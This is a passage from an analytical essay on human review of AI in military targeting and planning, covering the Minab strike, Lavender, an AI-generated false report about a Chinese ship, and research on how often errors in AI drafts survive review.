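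Publishing the Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this. The Pentagon opened it in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the results made public. Newsweek found that the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November. Everything known about the investigators' conclusions therefore comes from leaks, and officials who leak may prefer to blame old data or software instead of their colleagues.

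The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps the investigation exposed. Software that searched every database could have helped a busy officer by putting the analyst's note beside the target, but it couldn't have updated an old image. It would also need testing on targets with known warnings hidden in the records, because an officer who believes the software searches everything will have even less reason to look for a missing note.

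The strike described in the Minab accounts resembles the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had located the intended target by a flawed method, that databases meant to prevent such errors still had the embassy at its old address, and that an intelligence officer's doubts about the target hadn't stopped the strike. China never accepted that it was an accident. If Tenet's account is right, outdated records and an unheeded warning can produce this kind of strike without a machine proposing the target. That doesn't rule out a role for Maven at Minab, but the error alone is not evidence of automation bias.

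### A false report about a Chinese ship

Software also contributed to a near miss during the Iran war. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September, citing four people familiar with the incident. Other outlets' summaries of their report give the sequence:

1. In the spring, an analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
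2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, and commanders treated it as accurate.
5. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air.
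6. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

The analyst was the first person who could have stopped the error and, in these accounts, the only one between the chatbot's answer and the finished report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the report circulated once the analyst had formatted it. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst sent it up the chain of command. Neither article mentions a supervisor or second analyst checking it first, though one may have. An unknown number of officers then read the report and acted on it.

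The analyst is a plausible case of automation bias, having passed on the chatbot's conclusion even though the intelligence that officials later used to expose the error was available. Automation bias doesn't explain why the commanders trusted the report, because they didn't know that a machine was involved. According to the extract from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials discovered that AI had helped generate the report only when they dug into it. The commanders trusted it as a colleague's report, which is routine for them.

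Using AI for formatting probably did more damage here than one might expect. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Someone who reads an answer in a chat window knows it came from AI, but someone who reads the same claim in a standard report will reasonably assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence, as analysts normally do for such reports. Requiring analysts to mark any conclusion that came from AI, and to attach the intelligence behind it, would give the next reader a reason to check it.

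Several facts that would help explain the failure are missing. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, notes that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built by the government. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot invented the cargo, but a chatbot could also misread an ambiguous manifest entry or connect the ship with intelligence about a different one. These summaries also don't explain what prompted officials to look again. They may check the evidence before every boarding, which would be a working safeguard, though a dangerously late one, or the error may have been caught by luck because one officer happened to be curious.

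The military has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A defence official told Ornedo's outlet, the Daily Beast, that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but it's only a guess whether that would have led to fighting.

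CNN's sources also said that different parts of the military use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. According to The Maritime Executive, the sources said that comparable errors had happened before. If senior officials knew about those errors and still set no standard, they were accepting a risk much as the Israeli commanders reportedly did, though in this case nobody seems to have measured the risk.

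### Which causes the evidence can separate

The table sets out what the reporting supports for each event. The Lavender column follows the officers' account, which the Israeli military disputes.

| Cause | Lavender | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Contributed to some errors, such as phones that had changed hands | Well supported: outdated intelligence and imagery | Unclear: the reported error was the chatbot's conclusion |
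| Policy that set the threshold | Well supported: commanders accepted about 10% errors and required little checking | Partly supported: staffing cuts, but the checks required for this target are not public | Partly supported: no common standard for verifying AI output |
| Too little time | Reported, but commanders controlled the pace | Unknown for this target | Unknown for the analyst; officials later found time to check |
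| Undue trust in the machine | Hard to separate from following the policy | Alleged by officials, without published details | Likely for the analyst; doubtful for commanders unaware of the AI |

The finding of bad data at Minab is probably the firmest of these, because two news organisations' accounts of the investigation both describe information that was out of date or didn't reach the people who needed it. The public evidence can't show whether better data alone would have prevented the strike, or whether a more careful officer could have prevented it with the data available. If the officers are telling the truth, policy explains the Lavender case better than automation bias does. Undue trust is the most likely explanation for the analyst's mistake in the ship incident, but that judgement depends on four anonymous sources and a short description of what the analyst did.

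Time pressure is the hardest cause to assess. Journalists can count strikes per day, but the time reviewers spend on each target is known only from logs or officers' recollections. Even logs of review times wouldn't show why a review was short. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a target because 50 more names are waiting, or because the machine is usually right.

Rejection rates would be more informative. If people check a sample by hand and find ten wrong names in every hundred, but reviewers reject only one in every hundred, review removes at most a tenth of the errors. A headquarters could compare the rate before and after giving reviewers more time, or before and after hiding which targets came from software. If reviewers correctly rejected more targets when they had more time, haste was part of the problem, and if they did so when the source was hidden, trust in the machine was too.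 Armies could run both tests on old targets without risking anyone's life.

The known cases also can't show how often human review fails, because they became news by going wrong or nearly going wrong. Review eventually worked in the ship incident, which probably came to light because aircraft were already flying and the ship was Chinese. The press would be much less likely to learn of an officer who rejected a bad target from Maven or corrected a chatbot's error at a desk.

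### From a target to a plan

Each of these errors began with one factual claim: that a man was a militant, a building was a military site, or a ship was carrying weapon parts. An operations order contains many such claims, along with judgements about risk and timing that nobody can check against a database. A commander also approves far fewer orders than targets, and normally has more time for each, so a 20-second review of a target is very weak evidence of how commanders read a plan.

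The ship incident bears most directly on plans, because a false report set one in motion. In the published accounts, AI produced the report and people prepared the interception, perhaps with excellent work on the aircraft and the boarding party. A commander could have compared three ways of boarding the ship, completely rewritten the best one and still sent troops after a cargo that wasn't there. Going back to the intelligence exposed the mistake. Improving the plan would not have done so, because every version would have relied on the AI's report.

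At Minab, the error concerned one site among more than a thousand. In a US Army order, a list of targets usually belongs in an annex, which commanders normally don't sign. A commander could therefore review the main text of an AI-drafted order carefully and never see the line that does the most harm. Reading every line isn't realistic at that scale, so somebody has to decide in advance which targets need a second look, such as any near a school or any whose latest image is more than a few months old.

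Lavender's lesson for plans is that a headquarters can decide, before any officer opens a draft, how closely its officers will check it. That lesson has little to do with the 20 seconds. If the procedure requires officers to confirm grid references and fuel figures but not assumptions, a wrong assumption will usually get through, whether or not they trust the software.

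## How much of a draft survives review

No one has published a survival rate for AI-drafted military orders. Scale AI's 36% figure for Thunderforge measures planning time, and the Army Research Laboratory's account of COA-GPT at Fort Irwin doesn't report how often soldiers accepted or changed COA-GPT's plans. The other cases can't be averaged into a rate, because some are measured in words, some in errors and some in people who picked a particular route.

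The most direct measure of how often errors survive review comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor addressed all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The miss rate may differ for operations orders, which have more readers than a message to a patient and different kinds of error.

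| Case | Reviewer | Material | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues, Portland flight | Airline pilots | Computer's route | Share choosing that route | 9 of 10 who saw it first; 2 of 10 who sketched their own | Small groups; other routes were equally reasonable |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | Friend-or-foe advice | Wrong AI advice followed | About 8% | Includes cadets who were already wrong |
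| Shereshevsky and colleagues | Israeli military personnel | Proposed strikes | Approval by source | Lower for AI than for human analysts | Doesn't show how many bad strikes they approved |
| War College game | Staff team | Donovan's plan | Time to notice a resource problem | About 30 minutes | One team, no comparison |
| Modern War Institute, Fort Polk | Brigade staff | Draft order | Kinds of error caught | Unit names, phase lines, control measures, timings | No count of errors caught or missed |
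| Henley, third Air Force trial | Unnamed raters | Courses of action | Viability | 97% for the best software, 48% for people | Rates the plans, not what reviewers did with them |
| Chen and colleagues | Cancer specialists | Replies to invented patients | Length before and after editing | 169 words, then 160 | Doctors had to start from the draft |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Dutch clinicians | Replies to patients | Words kept | Median 86%, in 227 of 919 replies | Clinicians chose which drafts to use |
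| Yesil, children's emergency department | Doctors | Discharge papers | Errors left in | 20 of 44 | Counts only the errors researchers found |
| PcMED Project | Primary care doctors | Replies to patients | Faulty drafts missed | Two-thirds | Simulation with four faulty drafts |
| Steiker and colleagues | Houston judges | Prosecutors' findings | Findings adopted word for word | 95% | People wrote the drafts, and many may have been right |
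| Lavender | Israeli intelligence officers | Names of suspected militants | Time per name | About 20 seconds | Disputed; no rejection rate |

The cadets' 8% and the Houston judges' 95% aren't directly comparable, because the 8% is the share of wrong advice that cadets followed, while the 95% is the share of all findings, sound ones included, that judges adopted.

### Wording, course of action and frame

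A draft's wording can disappear while its advice survives. In one exchange from the Dutch hospital, the AI drafted a reply telling a patient that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and that it would be best to send a sample after that. The clinician's reply was more than twice as long and shared hardly a phrase with the draft. The clinician repeated the three-week figure but advised waiting four weeks, named the test, and explained what would happen if the result was high, which the draft hadn't mentioned. A comparison of the wording would show that almost none of the draft survived, even though the clinician kept its advice to wait before sending a sample.

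When reviewers edit a draft, they mostly change its substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 notes that AI had drafted from recorded consultations and clinicians had then edited. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures, 27% involved medication, and about 7% involved tone or how certain a statement sounded. These figures don't give a survival rate, because the sample left out notes that nobody edited. The researchers also didn't check whether the changes were correct.

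How much of a draft survives also depends on who reviews it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK family doctors, 41% of those using similar tools said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. These are the doctors' own estimates, but they suggest that users of a drafting tool differ too much for one survival rate to describe them all. Drafts in the same headquarters could survive at quite different rates under two commanders on alternating shifts.

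No military case shows how often a commander kept the course of action that AI recommended. The Fort Polk brigade's officers built their courses of action by hand, so they had no AI recommendation to keep. The best evidence still comes from the pilots, because some of them planned without a suggestion and provide a baseline.

The frame is the hardest of the three to count. Chen and colleagues came closest in the Boston experiment, where they compared the topics in each reply and found that the edited replies covered much the same topics as the drafts. No military case includes a similar comparison, but two show how AI can influence the frame before anybody drafts a plan. At Fort Polk, AI processed more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days for the brigade's intelligence section, according to Breaking Defense. Reading them at one a minute would take about 42 hours of work a day. The staff therefore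 probably based its later orders on a picture of the enemy that AI had helped to assemble.

In the Army staff college's exercise with an AI higher headquarters, the organisers fed the AI's own summaries back to it for reference. Small Wars Journal reports that by the third day it was projecting the enemy's movements and objectives five days ahead. This helped the staff plan further ahead, but a gap in the first day's summary could have carried over into the third day's, where a reviewing officer would have seen no sign that anything had been left out.

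### Did the draft change the choice?

One way to measure a draft's influence on the chosen course of action is to give similar commanders different drafts. Suppose ten commanders get a draft that favours attacking from the north, and ten others get an equally well-argued draft, based on the same facts, that favours the south. Nine commanders in the first group and three in the second choose north. If the groups were otherwise alike, switching the draft changed the share choosing north by 60 percentage points.

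The 90% agreement in the group with the northern draft doesn't show how many commanders the draft anchored, because some might have chosen north without it. Suppose that six in ten similar commanders choose north with no draft. Then of every ten commanders given the draft, nine agreed with it, but about six would have gone north anyway, and the draft accounts for roughly three. If nine in ten had chosen north unaided, the 90% agreement would be consistent with the draft having no effect.

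Using two opposed drafts also makes the effect easier to detect. With ten commanders in each group, a gap of nine against three would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the drafts made no difference, by Fisher's exact test. Comparing the northern draft with no draft would give a gap of nine against six, which would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The no-draft group is still needed to tell whether one draft caused most of the difference.

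Even a 60-point shift could have causes other than anchoring. The commanders might have followed the draft because it was already written, or because they thought the software had a good record. The shift also wouldn't show that anyone chose badly. If north and south are equally good, a commander loses nothing by taking the route in the draft, although an enemy who could guess which route the software tends to pick would gain a real advantage.

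The test can miss a frame that both drafts share. If both treat the ford as impassable, both groups of commanders may leave it unguarded, and the test will show no difference between them on that point. To detect this, an experimenter could give one group a draft that mentions the ford as a possible crossing and the other a draft that omits it, then count how many commanders in each group post a guard there. A third group working only from the map would show how many commanders think of the ford unprompted.

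### Do reviewers miss omissions more often?

Reviewers seem more likely to correct a wrong grid reference than to add a missing one. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a paper about lawyers' use of AI, argues that nothing in a document points to what it lacks, so reviewers can find an omission only by redoing the work. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), also suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot. The Taiwan exercise at the War College fits this view, since neither the students nor Donovan raised the subject.

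In one study, automated checkers were worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed, added or altered one fact in each of a set of accurate clinical notes. They asked language models to score the flawed and intact versions against the transcript of the consultation. Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the two apart when a fact had been added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when one had been removed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

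The evidence about people is much less consistent. Fox and colleagues cite a study, apparently the Biro experiment, as finding that doctors caught omissions about as often as stated errors, between a quarter and a third of each. In PcMED Project's figures, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft and the average was about 13, which also suggests that no draft was much harder than the rest. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors commenting on AI summaries of patients' records complained of missing or confusing information more often than of invented facts. Guo and colleagues counted 1,804 word-level changes, of which 556 were insertions. Many insertions probably added a qualifying word rather than a forgotten fact, but the clinicians also added findings from their own examinations that the draft had left out.

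Errors that are visible in the draft can also survive review. In the children's emergency department, doctors left 16 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations in the discharge papers.

The cases therefore suggest that reviewers notice a gap when they know, from somewhere other than the draft, what belongs there. A doctor who examined a patient's hand knows that the note should mention it. The students at the War College had the same papers as Donovan, and those papers didn't mention Taiwan. The cases don't support a broader rule that people fix visible details and miss omissions.

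Attitudes to blame may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An officer may therefore worry more about writing a wrong frequency into an order than about leaving out one that a battalion needed.

Reviewers have reason to look for invented material as well as gaps. O´Kane and colleagues report one set of estimates in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained invented material, and material from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript was left out. But 44% of the inventions were serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Serious errors of the two kinds were therefore about equally common, at roughly six per thousand sentences, though one rate is based on sentences in the notes and the other on sentences in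 the transcript. Their review also cites evidence that AI was less likely than clinicians to leave information out, so having people write the drafts instead wouldn't necessarily prevent omissions.

Fox and colleagues found that their checkers did better when told to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, rather than asked what was missing. The two methods that worked this way flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of intact notes. Those results are modest, but a staff could borrow the method by listing every task and deadline in the division's order before opening the brigade's draft. With that list, officers could catch a dropped task, but not the ford unless the division had mentioned it.

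### Estimating the errors everyone missed

Measuring the share of errors that survive review requires knowing how many errors the draft contained, and that count depends on the reviewer. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-written notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

Two independent checkers can supply a rough estimate of the total, including errors that neither of them noticed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a draft order, the other finds 10, and 8 are common to both lists. The first checker found 8 of the second one's 10, which suggests that the first catches about 80% of errors. If 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 15:

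12 × 10 / 8 = 15

One checker found 12 errors and the other found 10. Eight of these were the same, so together they found 14 different errors. The estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8), so both checkers missed about one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches.

The calculation assumes that all errors are about equally easy to find and that when one checker misses an error, the other is no more likely to miss it too. The second assumption often won't hold for officers from the same staff. Suppose the order also contains five errors that neither can see, because both believe the ford is too deep and never question anything that follows from that belief. The true total is now 20, but the checkers still find 12 and 10 errors, with 8 in common, so the estimate is still 15. Similarly, if both officers tend to find the obvious mistakes and miss the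 subtle ones, their lists will match closely and make the review look more complete than it was.

Fox and colleagues give a real example of a shared blind spot. They had two different language models check 131 notes, each of which lacked a known fact. One model flagged 27 notes and the other flagged 29. In 33 of the notes, the fact was missing from its proper place but was still mentioned elsewhere, and neither model flagged any of these. Both models had worked from identical lists of facts. If both had flagged the same 25 notes, a hypothetical number, the formula would have estimated a total of about 31 instead of 131.

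A military order could contain the same kind of error if it mentioned a minefield in the engineers' annex but not in the instructions to the battalion that has to cross it. A checker searching for the word "minefield" would find it in the annex and miss the omission.

The estimate is more useful when the checkers work differently. One could start from the draft and the other from the map and the division's order, without seeing the draft until the end. Someone also needs to check both lists for false alarms, because a mistaken objection isn't an error found. The Modern War Institute article recommends naming a validator for each type of document. With only one validator per document, there is no overlap to measure, so a brigade would have to give at least some pages to two people.

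### What changes how much survives

The best evidence is for reviewers forming their own judgement before they see the draft. In Yan's randomised experiment, judging first cut the copying of misleading advice by nearly half. None of the military cases compared officers who judged first with officers who saw the draft first.

The effect of time per item is uncertain. Many of the worst cases involved short reviews, but none of them separates the effect of time from other causes. The Houston judges who signed findings within a day also routinely adopted whatever prosecutors sent. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the accounts of Lavender decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. An officer can't check 20 decisions in a minute, but it is unknown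 how many more errors the same officer would catch in ten minutes or an hour.

Better drafts deserve to survive review more often, but a run of good drafts may also make people check less, and the two effects are easy to confuse. At the New York health system, use of AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% as staff refined the instructions used to generate them, which may mean only that the drafts improved. The radiologists in *Augmentation or erosion?* all saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, so their results can't show how much of the harm from the wrong ones was due to the good record. To separate the two effects, a study would have to show the same faulty drafts to some reviewers after a string of good ones and to others who had seen no earlier drafts.

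How many errors survive review depends heavily on whether the reviewer can check them. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about an eighth. In the Biro experiment, about two-thirds of the faulty drafts got through. The two studies differ in many ways, but part of the gap probably comes from the type of error. Speech recognition tends to produce a word that looks wrong in its sentence, and a doctor may remember what they said, whereas a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence. An unfamiliar place name in an order poses the same problem, because it can be wrong and still look right.

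The New York staff were free to ignore their drafts and used about a fifth of them, whereas the Boston doctors had to start with a draft. Freedom to ignore the draft is also the hardest condition to interpret, because people who have it may just keep the drafts they already agree with.

### Why some studies find deference and others aversion

Much of the apparent conflict between findings of deference and aversion comes from measuring different things. Williams describes appropriate reliance by how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Studies that find deference usually count how many people followed wrong advice, while those that find aversion tend to look at how often people rejected good advice, or compare their response to a machine with their response to a human.

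The same officer can be found averse to AI in one study and deferential to it in another. Suppose an officer approves 60% of the machine's proposals and 80% of a human analyst's, without being able to tell the good ones from the bad. A study comparing the two sources would find aversion to AI. A study that planted errors would find deference, because the officer would approve 60% of the bad machine proposals. Both descriptions would be correct, and the remedy in either case would be to help the officer judge the proposals better. Telling the officer to trust the machine more or less would only raise or lower approvals of good and bad proposals together.

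People also start with different opinions of AI. In Kahn and colleagues' survey, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points. Among the young civilians, more agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, but a person's opinion of AI didn't predict whether they made that error once the model controlled for their group.

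The tasks also encourage different responses. The Israeli personnel were approving strikes that could kill civilians, while the pilots on the Portland flight had a route that looked sensible, with no error to put them off. A commander reading a draft order faces both situations at different points, so a study of the whole order could find both deference and aversion in the same person.

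## When the person who approves a draft is the decider

A person can have full power to reject an AI draft and still over-rely on it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. People who defend military AI often say that a human makes the final decision, as Petraeus and Anthropic's chief executive did after the Minab strike. That can be true whether the human contributed a lot or very little.

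"The human decided" can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The commander could have refused the draft | Rules that allow refusal, and signs that refusing was practical |
| The commander would have stopped a bad draft | How often similar commanders catch planted errors of that kind |
| A different draft would have led to the same order | Similar commanders given rival drafts, or a plan this commander recorded beforehand |
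| The commander can give their own reasons for the plan | Answers to questions that the draft doesn't answer |

The pilots on the Portland flight could refuse the computer's route, and at least one gave sensible reasons for taking it, but many would probably have flown a different route if they had drawn their own. Similarly, a commander who follows the software because it has the better record, which is justified deference, would have signed a different order if the software had proposed one. That may be wise, but it would be more accurate to say that the commander chose to rely on the software and that the software determined the plan.

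### Ten minutes at the river crossing

Suppose the brigade's AI has drafted the order for COA 2, which contains 20 decisions in 1,000 words. The commander corrects the fuel figure, moves one company from the northern bridge to the southern one, and signs after ten minutes. The ford stays unguarded because the draft lists it as impassable.

Reading the order without its annexes takes about four minutes, which leaves six of the ten minutes for the decisions, or 18 seconds each. But the ten minutes cover only the time between opening the draft and signing it, so the log doesn't show how much the commander had already thought about the plan. A commander who spent the morning at the map with the staff and settled on defending from the near bank could leave the same log as one who came straight from a meeting at division and first saw the plan in the draft.

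Both could have refused it. How much that power was worth depends on how much of the battalions' time a new order would have taken. Past refusals would be good evidence that commanders can refuse in practice. If no commander at the headquarters has ever sent a draft back, the drafts may all have been good, or refusing may never have been feasible.

The commander caught the error in the fuel figure but missed the one about the ford, so the claim that the commander stops bad drafts holds only for the first error. If the draft had contained no errors, the approval would have been no evidence either way. A headquarters could test its commanders by planting errors in exercise drafts. If it found, say, that they caught nine in ten wrong quantities but one in ten wrong assumptions, it could fairly say that they stop drafts with bad arithmetic.

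The two commanders differ most in whether a different draft would have led to a different order. The one who had planned at the map would probably have objected to a draft of COA 3. For the one who hadn't, the only evidence would come from something like the two-draft test, which would show how such commanders behave as a group but not what this one would have done. Even for the commander who had planned that morning, the planning limited the draft's influence only on the decisions it covered. If it settled the choice of bank, the position of the reserve and the use of explosives, the other 17 decisions came from the draft, and the commander changed one of them.

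Finally, somebody could close the order and ask each commander why the brigade is on the near bank. Both might answer that troops on the far bank would be cut off if the bridges had to be blown. One worked that out in the morning, and the other may have read it in the draft a few minutes earlier. Asking what would make them switch to COA 3 would reveal more, because the draft probably doesn't cover it. Asking why nobody is guarding the ford would reveal even more. Either commander could repeat the draft's claim that the water is too deep, but neither has a reason of their own.

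Naming the decider for each decision is therefore more accurate than naming one for the whole order. The commander who planned at the map decided to defend from the near bank. The software placed most of the units, and that commander accepted its placements. Neither commander decided to leave the ford unguarded, except in the sense that they could have refused the draft.

### What doctrine settles

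US doctrine treats the commander as the decider for the whole order. Under the U.S. Army's guide to command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), commanders assess the situation, make decisions and direct action with the support of their staffs. The guide states that "command is personal", meaning that an individual commands rather than a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority but stay responsible for their own decisions and for what their subordinates do or fail to do.

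This is a good rule for ensuring that somebody always answers for an order. But it isn't evidence of who made a particular choice, because commanders answer for things they never heard about. The brigade commander is responsible for the unguarded ford whether they weighed the risk for an hour or didn't know the ford existed. The "own mind" test for judges at least lets the losing side try to show that the judge never considered the matter.

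*ADP 6-0* also distinguishes the official authority that comes with rank from the personal authority that comes with experience, skill and example, and warns that official authority is rarely enough. A commander who can't explain a plan to the battalion commanders can still order them to carry it out, but they may have less confidence in the next plan.

In their Modern War Institute article, the Fort Polk captains base stricter limits on the same doctrine, under which commanders drive planning and staffs support it. They would keep AI from determining the commander's intent, choosing the decisive operation, authorising fire, accepting risk or signing orders. They want brigades to write these limits into their standing procedures before having to apply them under the pressure of operations.

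Requiring commanders to supply the intent asks more of them than a power to refuse does, because they must first have an intent of their own. But the recommended ban covers AI authorship only "without explicit human validation". If a brigade counted a ten-minute read as validation, it could let software write the intent and still follow the rule. Requiring the commander to dictate the intent before the software drafts anything would prevent this.

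### Options the commander never sees

Some critics think the important choices come before approval. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can settle which options reach a commander. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In a triage trap, the system shows one target and filters out the rest. Talbert describes someone who only confirms the output as "structurally present but functionally absent", and thinks doctrine on delegating authority doesn't help because it assumes that commanders can see their options.

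Talbert's own example comes from an exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras for the team playing the enemy. A role-player slipped out of a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's footage below better matches elsewhere, so anyone choosing among the top matches could have chosen freely but would not have seen the right footage. An analyst found the role-player only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested that the person had left. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration, not as proof of the argument. A guard watching a dozen screens could easily have missed the same person.

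Still, the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Training the brigade commander to doubt COA 2 won't add a COA 4 that puts a company at the ford. Talbert wants doctrine to state when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. Missile defence, where seconds count, would need looser rules.

Talbert also proposes two checks on the person approving a strike. An analyst would record a first judgement before seeing how confident the AI is, and the decision-maker would state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. The first check is weaker than the procedure Yan tested, because the analyst would already have seen the recommendation. The one-sentence reason would be some evidence that the approver had thought about the strike, as long as the software didn't write it. Talbert expects some people to comply as a ritual.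 In an operations order, a good sentence in favour of COA 2 could also fail to mention the ford.

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, worries about plans that leave too much undecided. Denzel is a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, where the staff used language models, mostly a Claude model inside Maven, in real campaign planning. The models easily produced orderly plans with balanced objectives. Such a plan can look finished even though nobody has chosen which objective gets lower priority when resources run short. Denzel has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as "an acceptable stand-in for decision".

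The river order could have this fault too. Suppose it requires the brigade to hold the crossing for two days and to preserve its strength for the next operation. Both aims are sensible, and a commander could approve them in a minute. But if holding through the second night would mean losing a battalion, the order doesn't establish which aim takes priority. Neither the software's draft nor the commander's approval settled that, so whichever officer is at the bridges that night will have to choose.

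Denzel also found the models useful. The planners had them describe their headquarters' purpose in several ways, and each description failed in a different place, usually by making one role serve another. So the planners recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one. Denzel thinks staffs should show commanders several framings and where each one fails. This is one planner's account, with no all-human team for comparison, but it shows how a staff can use AI drafts to find the decisions that only the commander can make.

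Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that designers can build political and ethical choices into a system where commanders won't see them. One example is the weight a COA scoring table gives to civilian harm. Their argument is theoretical, and a headquarters could address much of it by displaying the weights and having the commander set them.

### How different is a human staff?

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that commanders have always signed what their staffs drafted. This is a reasonable reply, because commanders took much of an order on trust long before AI, and a different staff would often have produced a different order.

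The complaint that commanders decide too little is also older than language models. A 2018 article from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, argued that the commander's role in decision-making had been "greatly reduced". It said staffs were preparing briefings for almost every step, which a fully involved commander wouldn't have needed. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO*, on large-scale combat, reports that in several big exercises, staff processes often failed to give commanders the information they needed to decide. If an AI did no better than these staffs, it would not have taken away a power that commanders were using well.

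But the staff officers who draft plans also know the unit. The engineer may know that half the bridging trucks broke down last week, and the operations officer may know which battalion is exhausted. Somebody could type these facts into the software, but much of what a staff knows never gets written down, often because nobody realises it matters until they see the plan.

Staff officers can also object without being asked. The supply officer, who has to make the fuel plan work, has reason to complain about a bad one. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), an account of Pentagon staff work, describes coordinating across offices as part of the job and each office consulted as another chance for somebody to disagree. An AI can write strong objections, as the one at Fort Polk did when the executive officer asked for hard questions, but somebody usually has to ask for them. Human dissent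 is unreliable too, since a major who can tell what the commander wants may keep quiet.

Third, a staff can answer the commander's questions about a plan. The officer who placed the guns can explain why, while software may give a justification that had nothing to do with the choice. Small Wars Journal's article on the AI higher headquarters lists as a benefit that one officer with no expertise in artillery or intelligence could write sound guidance across several specialities. That is a benefit in a training exercise short of experts. But in a real headquarters, an officer without that expertise who had to explain the artillery plan might have only the software's explanation to offer.

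So the defenders' reply is strongest where a headquarters uses AI to draft but keeps its staff. At Fort Polk, section chiefs who knew the plan checked the text, and the commander could question them. The reply is much weaker if a headquarters cuts those officers because software now writes their annexes. Canter wants to automate much of a staff officer's work, but warns that too much automation would weaken the staff's critical thinking and lose the chain of human accountability.

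### Throwaway courses of action

Human staffs have also long narrowed commanders' choices while appearing to widen them. Chersicla (2023), an Army strategist, describes the "throwaway COA" in *A Lesson from History* as an option that a planner presents assuming the commander won't pick it. He says planners may do this to steer the commander towards their favourite, because they think they already know what the commander wants, or because they have no time to develop a real alternative.

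Chersicla's warning, which comes from ancient Athens, is that people can choose an option its author never meant them to choose. In 415 BC the general Nicias opposed an invasion of Sicily. When his arguments failed, he described the huge force it would need, hoping that the cost would put the Athenians off. They took this as good advice, became keener on the invasion and sent him as one of its commanders, and he died there.

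The commander may still have made the decision even when some of the options are throwaways. Brender, a retired major who taught the planning process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) that staffs get used to producing a directed COA "with two throwaways". A directed COA is one the commander has already asked for, so the commander decided before the staff began. The two extra options only make it look as if the staff compared alternatives. If a planner had picked the favourite instead, the three slides would look the same, and an outsider couldn't tell who had chosen.

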